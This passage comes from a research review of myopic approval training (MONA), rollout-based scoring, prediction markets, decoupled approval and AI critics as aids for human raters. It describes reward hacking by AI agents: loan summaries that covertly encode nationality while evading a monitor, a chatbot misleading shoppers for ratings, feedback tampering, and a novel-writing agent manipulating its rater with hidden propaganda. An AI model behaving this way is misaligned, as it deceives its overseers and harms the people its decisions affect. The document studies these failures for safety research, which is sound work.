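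In the most extreme case, the rater plays out the whole task in the real environment and calculates approval from the final reward, exactly as in ordinary RL. The agent can then learn everything it could learn from ordinary RL, including every multi-step hack.

These methods are ordered with delegation as safer than a simulation in which the rater takes over, but whether it is safer depends on what the predictor reports. In the earlier invented example, such a simulation gives action C, the tampering set-up, a score of only 1. A well-informed market that forecasts measured reward gives it 15, although nobody has yet observed or simulated an outcome. A forecast can therefore reward a hack as strongly as a real result does, so outcome dependence alone is not a good enough measure of safety.

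### Ngo's objection

Five years before *MONA*, Ngo drew a more general conclusion from this problem. He argued that approval good enough to train a capable agent would bring back the incentive to manipulate the rater, even if the rater never saw an outcome.

Ngo starts from the requirement that the agent be competitive, meaning about as capable as one trained by ordinary RL. Myopic training passes no later rewards back, so the approval score has to contain all the information about a step's long-term value. To supply that information, the rater must predict what the step leads to, including the agent's own later steps. Ngo adds that a plan whose results would mislead the rater when they arrive can also mislead a rater who predicts them in enough detail. The rater will therefore approve of the first step of a manipulative plan, and training will reinforce it.

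Ngo's example is an agent that writes a bestselling novel, one paragraph per step. The agent plans a book that contains propaganda in favour of AI, too subtle to work in any single paragraph. To judge the first paragraph, the rater predicts the rest of the book, is swayed by the propaganda in the prediction, and scores the paragraph a little higher. The rater has to know whether the propaganda helps the book sell, and Ngo thinks they would have to analyse it closely to find out, so predicting that there will be propaganda without predicting its wording may not be enough.

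The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a rough prediction might be good enough to judge an honest plan but too vague to reproduce the effect of a manipulative one. Ngo thought the opposite was more likely, because engineering depends on exact details more than persuasion does. If the agent is building a rocket, he argued, the rater has to foresee months in advance which nuts and bolts it will need.

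Ngo's argument seems too strong. A rater who has approved the design of the rocket can later approve a bolt because the design calls for it, without predicting the flight again. Judging the design still requires foresight, but the rater mostly has to judge whether it follows known principles. The argument is stronger for steps that people can judge only by their effects on other people, such as a speech, an advertisement or a paragraph of a novel.

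Ngo also gave a mathematical reason to doubt that approval is a different kind of objective from reward. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $s'$ be the situation that follows. Then define an ordinary reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the maximum is the highest approval available at the next step. An agent trained by ordinary RL on $R$ has the same best actions as one trained myopically on $M$. For instance, suppose the rater gives a step 6 points, the best action at the next step would get 5, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The converted reward is $6 - 4.5 = 1.5$. Ordinary RL adds the discounted future value of 4.5 back and arrives at 6 again. Every approval function therefore has an equivalent reward function.

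Shah accepted the equivalence but saw no reason to make the conversion, because the rater has already worked out which steps deserve credit and the agent would have to work it out again. Alex Turner, another researcher in the discussion, objected that such an equivalence is too easy to establish, since even an agent that acts at random is optimal for some reward function of this kind. Turner argued that the important thing is how the rater arrives at the approval. Ngo himself noted that the equivalence fails if the agent can influence the training process, because then only the ordinary RL agent has a reason to steer towards steps where it can inflate its reward.

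### Small errors in approval and in reward

Shah defended approval mainly on the grounds that small errors in a reward function can create an incentive for catastrophic outcomes, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. For most simple reward functions, an agent that maximises reward would benefit from acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, whatever its task. An approval function encourages these things only if the rater thinks they are right.

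Shah gave the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to drive in circles and collect points instead of finishing the race. A person scoring each action would not have approved of the circling. Shah conceded that a person giving the reward might also have prevented it, but he claimed that people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards.

Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the rater bases approval on how many berries they expect each action to yield, and predicts correctly, the agent learns to seek power because power helps it collect berries. Shah answered that the rater would see the agent trying to take over the world and disapprove. Ngo responded that someone giving an ordinary reward could also penalise the attempt if they were equally able to notice it. He added that most approval functions may be safe, but that this doesn't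 help if none of the safe ones produce the behaviour people want.

Ngo and Shah traced their disagreement to whether people can approve of an action without estimating its consequences. Ngo thought competent approval would amount to estimating consequences. Shah thought people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people reject killing one person to save five with the organs, and he doubted that they reach this judgment by predicting outcomes. He agreed that a rater less capable than the agent would probably have to focus on consequences, but he hoped amplification could keep the rater more capable than the agent.

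Turner supported Shah with a different argument, that approval could produce a dangerous agent only if many separate judgments fit together into one dangerous plan. Ngo denied that the judgments were separate, since the rater asks the same question about every step. Abram Demski, who also took part, suggested that independent errors in different answers do little damage, but that a single mistaken belief affecting many answers can be as harmful as a flaw in an ordinary reward.

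Demski's distinction fits the gridworld experiments, in which independent random noise did less harm than Lindner had expected. It also suggests a risk in giving the rater an AI assistant. An unaided rater's mistakes vary with mood and attention, but if one AI system advises on every step, a blind spot in that system shifts all the scores in the same direction. Shah's argument is therefore stronger for many independent raters than for one rater with a single powerful assistant.

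### Foreseeing the score but not the route

Filan put Ngo's argument to Lindner, who accepted that a manipulative agent could be optimal even under myopic training. But he thought training was unlikely to produce one. In his view, the argument starts with an agent that already plans to deceive its rater, while training changes an agent gradually and reinforces whatever does slightly better at each point.

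Filan answered with a story in which gradual reinforcement is enough. An AI system that produces chemicals happens to produce a mildly toxic one that makes people feel good. The rater foresees being woozy and giving a thumbs-up, takes this as a sign that the system is on the right track, and approves now. Training then pushes the system towards stronger versions. Filan admitted that the story was unrealistic and needed a rather foolish rater. Lindner had no argument for why the method would work in that case, and said that the outcome reward was "leaking" into the approval.

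Filan concluded from this that approval is dangerous when the rater foresees that a step will lead to a high score but not that the agent will get it illegitimately. A rater who doesn't foresee the high score has no reason to approve of the step, and a rater who foresees both the score and the illegitimate way of getting it will disapprove.

Some invented numbers show how a helper can move a rater into this middle case. Let $f$ be the probability that the rater foresees a hack's high score, and let $u$ be the probability that a rater who foresees it also recognises the route as bad. The rater then approves of the hack with probability

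$$f\,(1-u)$$

Suppose an unaided rater has $f = 0.05$ and $u = 0.5$. They approve of the hack 2.5% of the time, mainly because they rarely see where it leads. A helper that only improves the forecast might raise $f$ to 0.9 and leave $u$ at 0.5, which raises the approval rate to 45%. If the helper also explains the route, $u$ might rise to 0.95, which would bring the rate down to 4.5%, still higher than with no help. At $f = 0.9$, the rater would have to recognise about 97% of bad routes to match the unaided rate. The improved forecast may be worth the added risk, since it also lets the rater approve of good steps they would otherwise miss.

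Lindner thought the middle case would be rarer than either of the safe ones. He found it hard to imagine a rater who predicts the future very well but doesn't realise that the path is bad. His view is plausible for raters who predict by imagining events in order, because they usually have to picture the path to reach the outcome, so they rarely have a high $f$ with a low $u$.

It is less plausible when the rater can predict success without picturing how it will come about. Filan's example was an agent that sets up an optimiser the rater can't see inside, which might be a computer program, a company or another person with instructions. The rater checks the optimiser's goal, correctly expects it to achieve that goal, and approves, but can't tell that it will use harmful means. Filan said that forbidding the agent to create optimisers would not be an easy fix, because so many things count as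 one, even talking with friends. Lindner replied that the rater in this example has moved the outcome reward earlier, by deciding in advance that anything that achieves the stated goal is good. He said that designers have to avoid this kind of approval but that his team had no general method for doing so.

### Prediction markets

Lindner agreed that prediction markets could produce the middle case. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts whose value depends on what happens. If a contract pays $1 when a loan decision earns its reward, a price of 70 cents means the traders put the chance at about 70%.

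An agent that ignores nationality gets about 70% of the loan decisions right, so the contract for a neutral summary should trade at about 70 cents. The contract for a summary with the telltale tone should trade close to $1 once some traders realise that the agent can use the tone in its decision. A rater who uses the price as the approval score therefore gives the hack a bonus of about 0.3. The traders make money by predicting the reward correctly and have no incentive to explain where it comes from.

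According to Lindner, a market might still work if all its participants were like the rater and didn't think of the hack, but it could fail as soon as some of them did. So the market is safest when its traders know little more about possible hacks than the rater does, which removes much of the reason for consulting them.

Repeated use makes this worse. Training involves many similar steps, and traders can see how earlier contracts paid out, so they can bet on wording that tends to precede a payout without understanding the agent's code. The price then becomes an estimate learned from past outcomes, even though traders set it before the present outcome is known. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues permit prediction markets but forbid step scores that developers reverse-engineer from outcomes, and a market like this one comes close to producing such scores.

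Designers could reduce the problem by basing contract payouts on auditors' verdicts instead of the measured reward. The auditors would examine the whole episode afterwards and look for illegitimate methods. In the loan task, they could change the applicant's nationality and check whether the decision changed. Traders who had noticed the telltale tone would expect a bad verdict and bid the price down. Audits are expensive, but the designers could audit a random sample of episodes and refund the contracts on the rest.

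However, the change makes the market only as trustworthy as the audit, because traders profit from knowing what the auditors will miss. A hack that the auditors can't detect would still have a high price, and the rater would still reward it.

### Decoupled approval

In 2020 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, including Ngo, proposed a related method, decoupled approval, for agents that can tamper with the feedback they receive, for example by interfering with the device that records the rater's scores. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the rater about the other, and training reinforces only the action the rater judged.

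To see why this helps, let $a$ be the action the agent carries out and $b$ the action it asks about. Suppose the honest approval for $b$ is $A(b)$ and that carrying out $a$ adds a corruption $c(a)$ to whatever score the rater gives. The average change to the policy is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(b)\,\big(A(b) + c(a)\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(b)\,A(b)\big]$$

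The term $\nabla \log \pi(b)$ is the direction in which training would adjust the policy to make $b$ more likely. It averages to zero over the policy's own choices. The agent draws $a$ and $b$ independently, so the corruption is equally likely to inflate the score of any action, and its effect cancels out on average. If $a$ and $b$ were the same action, the corruption would reinforce the tampering that caused it.

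The derivation assumes that the corruption adds the same amount whatever action the rater is judging. Tampering that inflated only the scores of harmful actions would not cancel out. Farquhar and colleagues describe decoupled approval as similar to MONA because both guide the agent with something other than its own future reward, but they say decoupled approval rests on stronger assumptions.

Decoupling also forces the rater to judge in advance, because the agent has not carried out the action in question. It can protect the channel that carries the rater's judgment, but it doesn't correct a mistaken forecast. In Filan's middle case, the rater expects a good result but misunderstands how it will come about, so their honest approval $A(b)$ is too high even though nothing has corrupted the score after the fact. The same problem arises if a market price supplies $A(b)$.

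### Asking how the result comes about

These cases suggest testing any helper by whether the rater can learn from it how a result comes about, and not only that the step will score well. A market price and the average reward from a batch of simulations both fail this test. A research report can pass if it identifies the mechanism, and so can an explanation from the agent. However, Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting the agent argue for its own step makes single-step hacks more likely.

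The same tool can pass or fail depending on what the rater sees. Lindner pointed out that if a simulator showed the chemist's rater taking the chemical and then approving of it, the rater would be more suspicious than if they had already taken it and were scoring at the end. A rater who saw only the simulated approval score would have no reason to be suspicious.

A helper that passes the test can still be unsafe if the rater doesn't understand how the agent reaches the outcome. A full transcript of the loan task contains the doubtful wording, but few readers would notice it without comparing summaries of otherwise identical applicants. In Ngo's example, a detailed forecast of the novel contains the propaganda. A shorter description of how the book will affect its readers might be safer, provided that the propaganda has not swayed the description's writer.

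Bare forecasts can still be useful if the rater treats them as a warning and not as a reward. Suppose a market predicts that the agent will decide correctly nearly every time after a certain summary, but what the rater can find in the summary explains a success rate of only 70%. The rater should investigate the gap of about 30 points. Under a strict version of the test, the rater would give no credit for the gap until someone had explained it, but this would also penalise honest plans that nobody can explain yet. Filan gave the example of an unusual business plan that a simulator predicts will do very well. If the rater is sceptical and the simulator is right, the agent will learn to run the business worse than it could have.

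## Do simulated rollouts give raters safe foresight?

Simulated rollouts can show a rater where a step leads, but a score calculated from the rollouts' results can bring back multi-step reward hacks, as Farquhar and colleagues found in their loan task. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) still recommend showing raters simulated consequences, because doing so made their chatbots more honest.

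### How a rollout scores a step

To score a step, a program starts from the situation just after it and lets some policy continue the task to the end. It records the total reward, goes back to the same starting point and repeats the process. The step's score is the average over all the runs. If $G_k$ is the total reward in run $k$ and there are $K$ runs, the approval for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

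$$r^{A}(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k$$

With enough runs, this average approaches the value function of the policy that continues the task, so rollouts are a practical way to estimate the kind of approval that Theorem C.4 assumes.

A few runs give only a rough estimate of how often a step leads to success. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points with eight runs and 5 with 100. The computation needed also grows quickly, since scoring every step of a 20-step task with eight runs each takes 1,520 simulated steps.

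Tree search uses the runs more selectively. It builds a tree of possible continuations, returns most often to the branches that have done well, and uses the results to score the original step. This gives proper credit to a good step that needs a precise follow-up, but it can also give credit to the first step of a hack that an ordinary continuation would almost never complete.

Designers choose who continues the task, where it continues and who judges the result. The rater, a frozen model or the agent itself may continue it, either in a simulator or in the real environment. The judge may be the task's own reward function or a person who examines the final situation. A hack earns credit only if whoever continues the task completes the hack, the hack works in that setting and the judge accepts the result. One sound choice can therefore be enough to block a particular hack. The six ways of producing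 approval that Farquhar and colleagues rank differ mainly in who continues the task and where, and much less in who judges.

### The loan experiment

In the loan task, all three choices allowed the hack. The researchers generated artificial applications for a $5,000 loan. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of the labels. Finally, they made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. This is why cash flow predicted the labels with 70% accuracy and nationality with 100%.

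A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The agent the designers want, which decides by cash flow, averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, while one that uses nationality can average 1.

Gemini 1.5 Flash served as the agent, and a frozen copy monitored the summaries the agent based its decisions on. The monitor scored each summary from 0 to 10 for how much it mentioned or hinted at nationality, and each point reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The researchers compared three ways of training the agent.

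| Training method | What reinforced the summary | Did loan decisions depend on nationality? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | The monitor's score and the reward for the later decision | Yes |
| MONA with an AI rater | The monitor's score | No |
| MONA with rollouts | The reward for a frozen model's decision | Yes |

The swap of applicants' nationality described earlier hurt the agent trained with ordinary RL but not the one trained with MONA and an AI rater, which earned about 0.4 with or without the swap. The monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 for both agents, so its scores did not reveal the difference.

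For the third method, the researchers kept the training myopic but had a frozen model read each summary and make the loan decision. The summary's approval was now the reward for that decision. The agent could no longer gain by setting up its own later decision, but it could still gain by influencing the frozen model. Its summaries quickly began to convey the applicant's nationality.

Suppose, for illustration, that the frozen model decides correctly 70% of the time from a neutral summary and 85% of the time from one that conveys nationality. The average rewards are then 0.4 and 0.7, so the hack earns 0.3 more in the rollouts. The frozen model doesn't need to be trained in the hack, as long as its decisions respond to the summary.

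Freezing the model may still give some protection. Another test gave a frozen model the summaries that the ordinary RL agent wrote at different points in training. Early on, the frozen model got nearly as much reward from them as the agent did, so the agent was mostly exploiting habits that the model already had. By the end, the frozen model got only about half as much, because the agent had learned to use its own summaries in ways the frozen model could not. Approval based on frozen rollouts would reward the early version of the hack but not the later improvement.

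In a comment on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, a contributor to the MONA project had foreseen this weakness in a related method. In that method, a strong model writes part of a chain of reasoning, a weaker model finishes it, and the strong model receives the resulting reward. This ties the reward to real results, but it needs more training data, and the strong model might manipulate the weaker one into completing a multi-step hack. Another commenter added that the method would work only if the weaker model rejected bad suggestions very reliably.

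### Hindsight simulation

Liang and colleagues started from a different failure, in which training on customer ratings rewards a shopping chatbot for exaggerating. Customers often rate the chatbot at the end of the conversation, before they have used what they bought. Their rating therefore reflects how well they expect the purchase to turn out, which the chatbot can influence.

The team's remedy, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), is to delay the rating. The customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates the outcome, and the evaluator then rates the conversation.

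They tested it in simulated shopping, restaurant recommendation and course advice. In the shop, the chatbot knows the prices and features of three products, though some features may be unspecified. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but doesn't see the features. After asking questions, the customer buys one product or nothing.

The researchers scored each customer's outcome using a measure they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customer and the evaluator and simulated the outcomes. The chatbots were smaller Llama models, trained on 10,000 comparisons in each setting.

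Llama-2-7B, trained on immediate ratings with a standard RL algorithm, reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. With hindsight simulation, the rating was 0.41 and the utility was 0.18. Even when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, the utility was 0.12, so a crude simulation provided most of the benefit.

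The team then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, half of whom talked to each version.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People who talked to the hindsight-trained chatbot were about as satisfied at first as those who talked to the one trained on immediate ratings, and much more satisfied later. This is good evidence that the method reduces false claims about products, but the evidence that it reduces sycophancy in general is weaker. One benchmark measures how far a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change (lower is better). The original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the hindsight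 version 0.667.

The rating can also miss some bad advice. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot wrongly told someone that no product met their requirement, that person would never learn of the mistake.

### Why the two teams recommend opposite things

Liang and colleagues see the rater's forecast as vulnerable because the chatbot's words influence it. A simulator can predict how a product will perform without reading the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to mislead it. The conversation affects the simulated outcome only through the customer's decision.

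But in the loan task, the agent's summary earned its extra reward by influencing a decision. Such influence is mostly harmless in the shop, because the chatbot does well only if it leads the customer to a product that meets the requirement. The loan reward is flawed because it is given for decisions based on nationality. Looking at outcomes can usefully expose a false promise, but it does harm when an outcome looks good for a bad reason.

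The two teams are also trying to prevent different failures. Farquhar and colleagues leave single-step hacks, such as sycophancy, to other forms of rater assistance. Their method alone would not stop a chatbot from lying about 8K resolution, since the lie can earn a high score in a single reply. They consider it safer to keep outcomes out of the ratings for future superhuman models.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how much of the outcome an evaluator needs to see. Suppose the evaluator compares two conversations after seeing $N$ steps of each outcome. Cutting the outcomes off there changes the difference in total reward by at most

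$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $N = 10$, the bound is about 90 times the range of rewards for one step. It takes about 460 steps to bring it down to the size of that range. The guarantee is therefore weak for short simulations of long tasks.

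The proof also assumes that the evaluator's preferences follow the true reward of whatever they see, apart from random noise. This excludes outcomes that look good but are not, which MONA is meant to guard against. The theorem therefore shows that looking further ahead helps an evaluator who can recognise a good result. The loan experiment is an example of what can happen when a flawed reward is used to judge the result.

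### From mathematics to simulated users

Researchers first used rollouts to label language models' steps in mathematics. Math-Shepherd, from 2024, scored each step by how often a model continuing from it reached the right answer, and trained a reward model on those scores. Process advantage verifiers, from later that year, score each step by how much it changes a separate model's chance of completing the solution correctly. Both methods break MONA's rule, but the risk is smaller in mathematics than in most tasks because a program can check the final answer.

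Newer methods apply the same idea to conversations, where success is harder to judge. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes rewarding each reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. A program simulates several ways the conversation might continue and scores each one as a whole, so a clarifying question can earn credit for the better answer it makes possible. This method breaks MONA's rule if the simulated results set the score directly. The rule mentions only real consequences, but the loan experiment suggests it must also cover simulated ones.

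*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) uses a similar score to train a model to ask users better questions. Each question earns

$$R_{\text{turn}} = R_{\text{imm}} + Q_{\text{la}}$$

Here $R_{\text{imm}}$ rewards the information the question gains immediately, and $Q_{\text{la}}$ is the average final score over sampled continuations of the conversation. The method does not satisfy the rule because $Q_{\text{la}}$ comes from outcomes. MONA's objective looks similar, but its estimate of later value comes from a rater's judgment.

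Looking further ahead does not always improve training. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that scores a reply by how it affects a simulated user over the following turns. Simulating two turns worked best, because a shorter simulation missed delayed effects and a longer one added noise from later replies. A two-turn limit also means that schemes that take longer to work earn no reward, although a reply that manipulates the user's mood for two turns could still score well. The method fails the rule too, but its short horizon should limit the damage.

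Two other methods use simulated users in different ways:

- *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) applies tree search to a system that chooses which of several language models should answer each turn. A simulated user continues the conversation, a reward model scores the replies, and the system learns to imitate the best paths. It fails the rule because simulated results determine which choices it learns.
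- *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a user simulator, freezes it, and then runs multi-turn RL on whole conversations with it. This is ordinary RL in a simulator, so it fails as well. The method also turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on single replies. These notes come from simulated consequences too, but a rater could at least read them and check the reasons.

The developers of these systems wanted better conversation partners and were not trying to satisfy MONA's rule. Whether breaking that rule does harm depends on how well the final score matches what people want. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives some reason for concern. The researchers trained a model in conversations with simulated users and rewarded it with the average of a reward model's scores for its replies. Simulating the user's responses did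 not correct the reward model's flaws, and the trained model still hacked the reward, partly with the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as packing several questions into one reply.

Simulated users can also respond differently from real people. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested language models that played students with a particular misconception. The simulated students tended to drop the misconception and solve the problem afresh, and it made little difference whether the tutor's feedback addressed it. A tutor trained on rollouts with them would get about as much reward for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one. Some weaker models responded to the mere presence of detailed feedback, which would train the tutor to write at length.

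### Does a simulation tell the rater anything new?

A world model predicts what the environment will do after an action. In WebDreamer, a language model predicts the result of each possible action on a website and then scores the actions. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that WebDreamer raised a web agent's success rate from 26% to 37%. Using such predictions to score steps in training would satisfy MONA's rule, because the rater would only be making its own forecast in more detail. Other systems train a world model on recorded results. The more accurate such a model becomes, the more its rollouts resemble the real outcomes that the rule excludes.

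Chen and Chen tested whether a model learns anything from its own predictions. They used ALFWorld, a text-based household environment where an agent has to find objects and, for example, heat or clean them. At each of 1,590 decision points, a language model rated four possible actions from 1 to 9. The researchers changed only the note that accompanied each action. They used a planning program to determine which action was best. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which the model rated a best action highest.

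| Note with each action | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 27 billion | Gemma, 31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Qwen's simulation | 72.6 | 85.2 | 84.3 |
| What would really happen next | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

The models' own simulations made almost no difference. The models did use the notes, since notes that described the wrong action lowered accuracy. In one case, the Llama agent was standing at a garbage can next to the CD it needed. It first gave a score of 6.82 to going to that same garbage can, a useless move. It then predicted that it would arrive there and find the CD, and raised the score to 7.47, above the 7.34 it had given to picking up the CD. The score fell to 5.04 when the researchers showed the agent the true result, that nothing happens.

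These were decisions by finished models, not scores used in training, but they matter for the approval ceiling. Imagining the future adds little to a single judgment if the rater already uses what it knows. Llama gained 5 points from Qwen's simulations because Qwen knew things Llama did not. To see further, a rater therefore has to rely on a better-informed predictor, whose errors are harder to catch.

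Seeing the real next situation helped by 8 to 11 points, and it helped most, by about 20 points, when the best action was to look somewhere the agent had not yet looked. Shah's exception would let raters see the real next situation, and the experiment suggests that this could be valuable.

Self-simulation did help over whole tasks. Qwen's success rate rose from 81.3% to 90.3%, about the same as with true observations, even though about two thirds of the target objects it went to look for were not where it expected them. A note that only repeated what the agent had seen earlier raised the rate to 87.3%, so much of the benefit seems to have come from reminding the model of things it already knew. Such reminders could help raters of long tasks without reducing safety, since they contain nothing about what the current step will cause.

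### Would showing the rater the whole path repair the fault?

In the loan experiment, the rollouts produced only a number. If raters also saw the simulated path, they might notice the hack and refuse to reward it. The hack is easy to notice in the shop, because the path ends with a customer whose new television lacks 8K resolution. But the loan path shows a normal-looking summary followed by a reasonable decision, and a rater who saw only that would probably approve.

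The rater would do better with two simulated paths for the same applicant, listed as Welsh in one and English in the other, as in the audits described earlier. The rater would not have to suspect nationality in advance, because a program could vary each of the application's seven fields in turn, including age, gender and occupation, and report which ones changed the decision. This is practical for a short form, but in an open-ended task nobody could list everything that might matter.

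One cautious rule would be for the rater to score the step before seeing any rollout, and then only lower the score. This rule could still reward the hack if the rater deducted points for wrong decisions. Suppose a neutral summary and one that carries nationality both start at 0.8, and the rater deducts 0.5 for every wrong decision in the rollouts. A neutral summary with 30% wrong decisions would lose 0.15 on average, while one that carries nationality and always leads to correct decisions would lose nothing. The rater would have to deduct points only when a rollout revealed misconduct, such as a false claim or a decision that changed with nationality. This would catch the chatbot's lie about the television without favouring steps that lead to high measured reward.

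No one appears to have tested whether letting raters see the path stops a multi-step hack. Evaluators in the study by Liang and colleagues saw simulated outcomes, but the failure there was misleading advice within one conversation. Heath lists approval based on rollouts, continued by either the rater or the agent, as future work in the gridworld. Researchers could test the question directly in the loan task by training one agent on rollout scores alone, a second with a rater who sees one path for each summary, and a third with a rater who sees matched paths. They could then swap the applicants' nationality and compare how much each agent's decisions change.

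## Do AI critics and evidence search improve a rater's judgment of a step?

An AI system can also help raters without simulating the rest of the task. It can criticise the step, score it, or look up relevant facts. Researchers have tested such help mostly on finished answers, such as summaries, code or factual claims, and rarely on steps in a long task. AI critics find many flaws that people miss, but people who see an AI system's verdict tend to follow it even when it is wrong.

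### What each form of help adds

Suppose an agent has to speed up an online shop. It proposes to store copies of the shop's pages so the server doesn't have to rebuild them for every visitor. The code contains a mistake that can show one customer's basket to another. The plan will also cause a problem later, when the shop changes its prices and the stored copies still show the old ones.

An AI critic writes a list of problems. It can point to the line that mixes up the customers, since that error is already in the code, but it can warn about the old prices only by predicting how people will use the shop later. Evidence search retrieves quotations from outside sources, such as the software's manual or another company's account of the same failure. These can improve the rater's forecast by showing what usually follows a step of this kind, and the rater can check them. An AI score, such as 8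 out of 10, may include a forecast, but the rater can't see the reasons for it. Routing sends each case to an AI rater or a person, depending on who is likely to judge it better, but gives neither of them new knowledge.

All of these satisfy MONA's rule as long as the helper has no information about what the step caused. Evidence search needs care, though, because if it covers logs of the agent's earlier runs, the rater can learn that similar steps tended to earn a high reward, as traders in a repeated prediction market can.

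A rater can sometimes foresee a problem by noticing a flaw that is already present. If a critic had pointed out the ten identical tests in DeepMind's coding experiment, the rater would have had a clear reason to mark them down. But a critic reading the loan summaries one at a time would probably have missed their doubtful tone.

### Critics find flaws but not hidden merits

In early OpenAI experiments on critics, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries of short texts, as reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. People who saw eight of its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. When writers deliberately hid a flaw in a summary, raters with help found it 45% of the time and raters without help 27%, so even with help they missed more than half. About the same share of criticisms was valid in both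 groups (71% and 73%), which suggests that the help did not simply lead people to accept bad complaints.

The same study found that models were better at recognising a flawed summary than at pointing out the flaw. Larger models did not clearly close the gap. A model's score may therefore reflect knowledge that its critique leaves out, but the rater can't check that knowledge.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than paid reviewers, who took about 50 minutes per task, but it also reported more nonexistent bugs and more trivial problems. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many problems as CriticGPT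 did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that reviewers with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time.

CriticGPT was also useful outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. Where it reported a problem, they asked a person to recheck the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who checked supposedly flawless answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Selection may explain part of the gap, since the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

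McAleese and colleagues did not train a coding model on the assisted ratings because it would have cost too much. They warned that critics might remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones. The code was also short, and they noted that it did not represent the agents they expected in the future.

Critics seem likely to do more to protect against hacking than to raise the approval ceiling. In the summary experiment, raters gave model-written summaries an average of 4.9 out of 7 with help, down from 5.6 without it. If raters mark down flawed steps in the same way, the agent learns sounder ones instead. But a critic that only looks for faults can't show the rater the hidden merit of a strange step. To approve of a move like AlphaGo's move 37, a rater would need an explanation of why it was good. A critic that invented problems would make approval even less likely.

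### Evidence works better than verdicts

The most detailed comparison of different kinds of help comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to fact-check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. Specially trained raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

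Their AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with access to a search engine. It broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

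The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, a majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending only these sentences to people raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%.

The figures imply that the AI rater misjudged about 236 sentences, and that routing would not send about 125 of those to a person because the AI rater was confident about them. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same data they used to measure the benefit, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

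They then tested nine forms of help, each with a separate group of about 70 people. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences for two of these forms and for people without help. The last figure is approximate because it is calculated from the other two in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
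| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed them too readily, which is called over-reliance. They did well when the AI was right, but much worse than people without help when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quotations did better than people without help when the AI was right, and no measurably worse when it was wrong. Neither search results without selected quotations nor arguments for both verdicts, as in a debate, made much difference.

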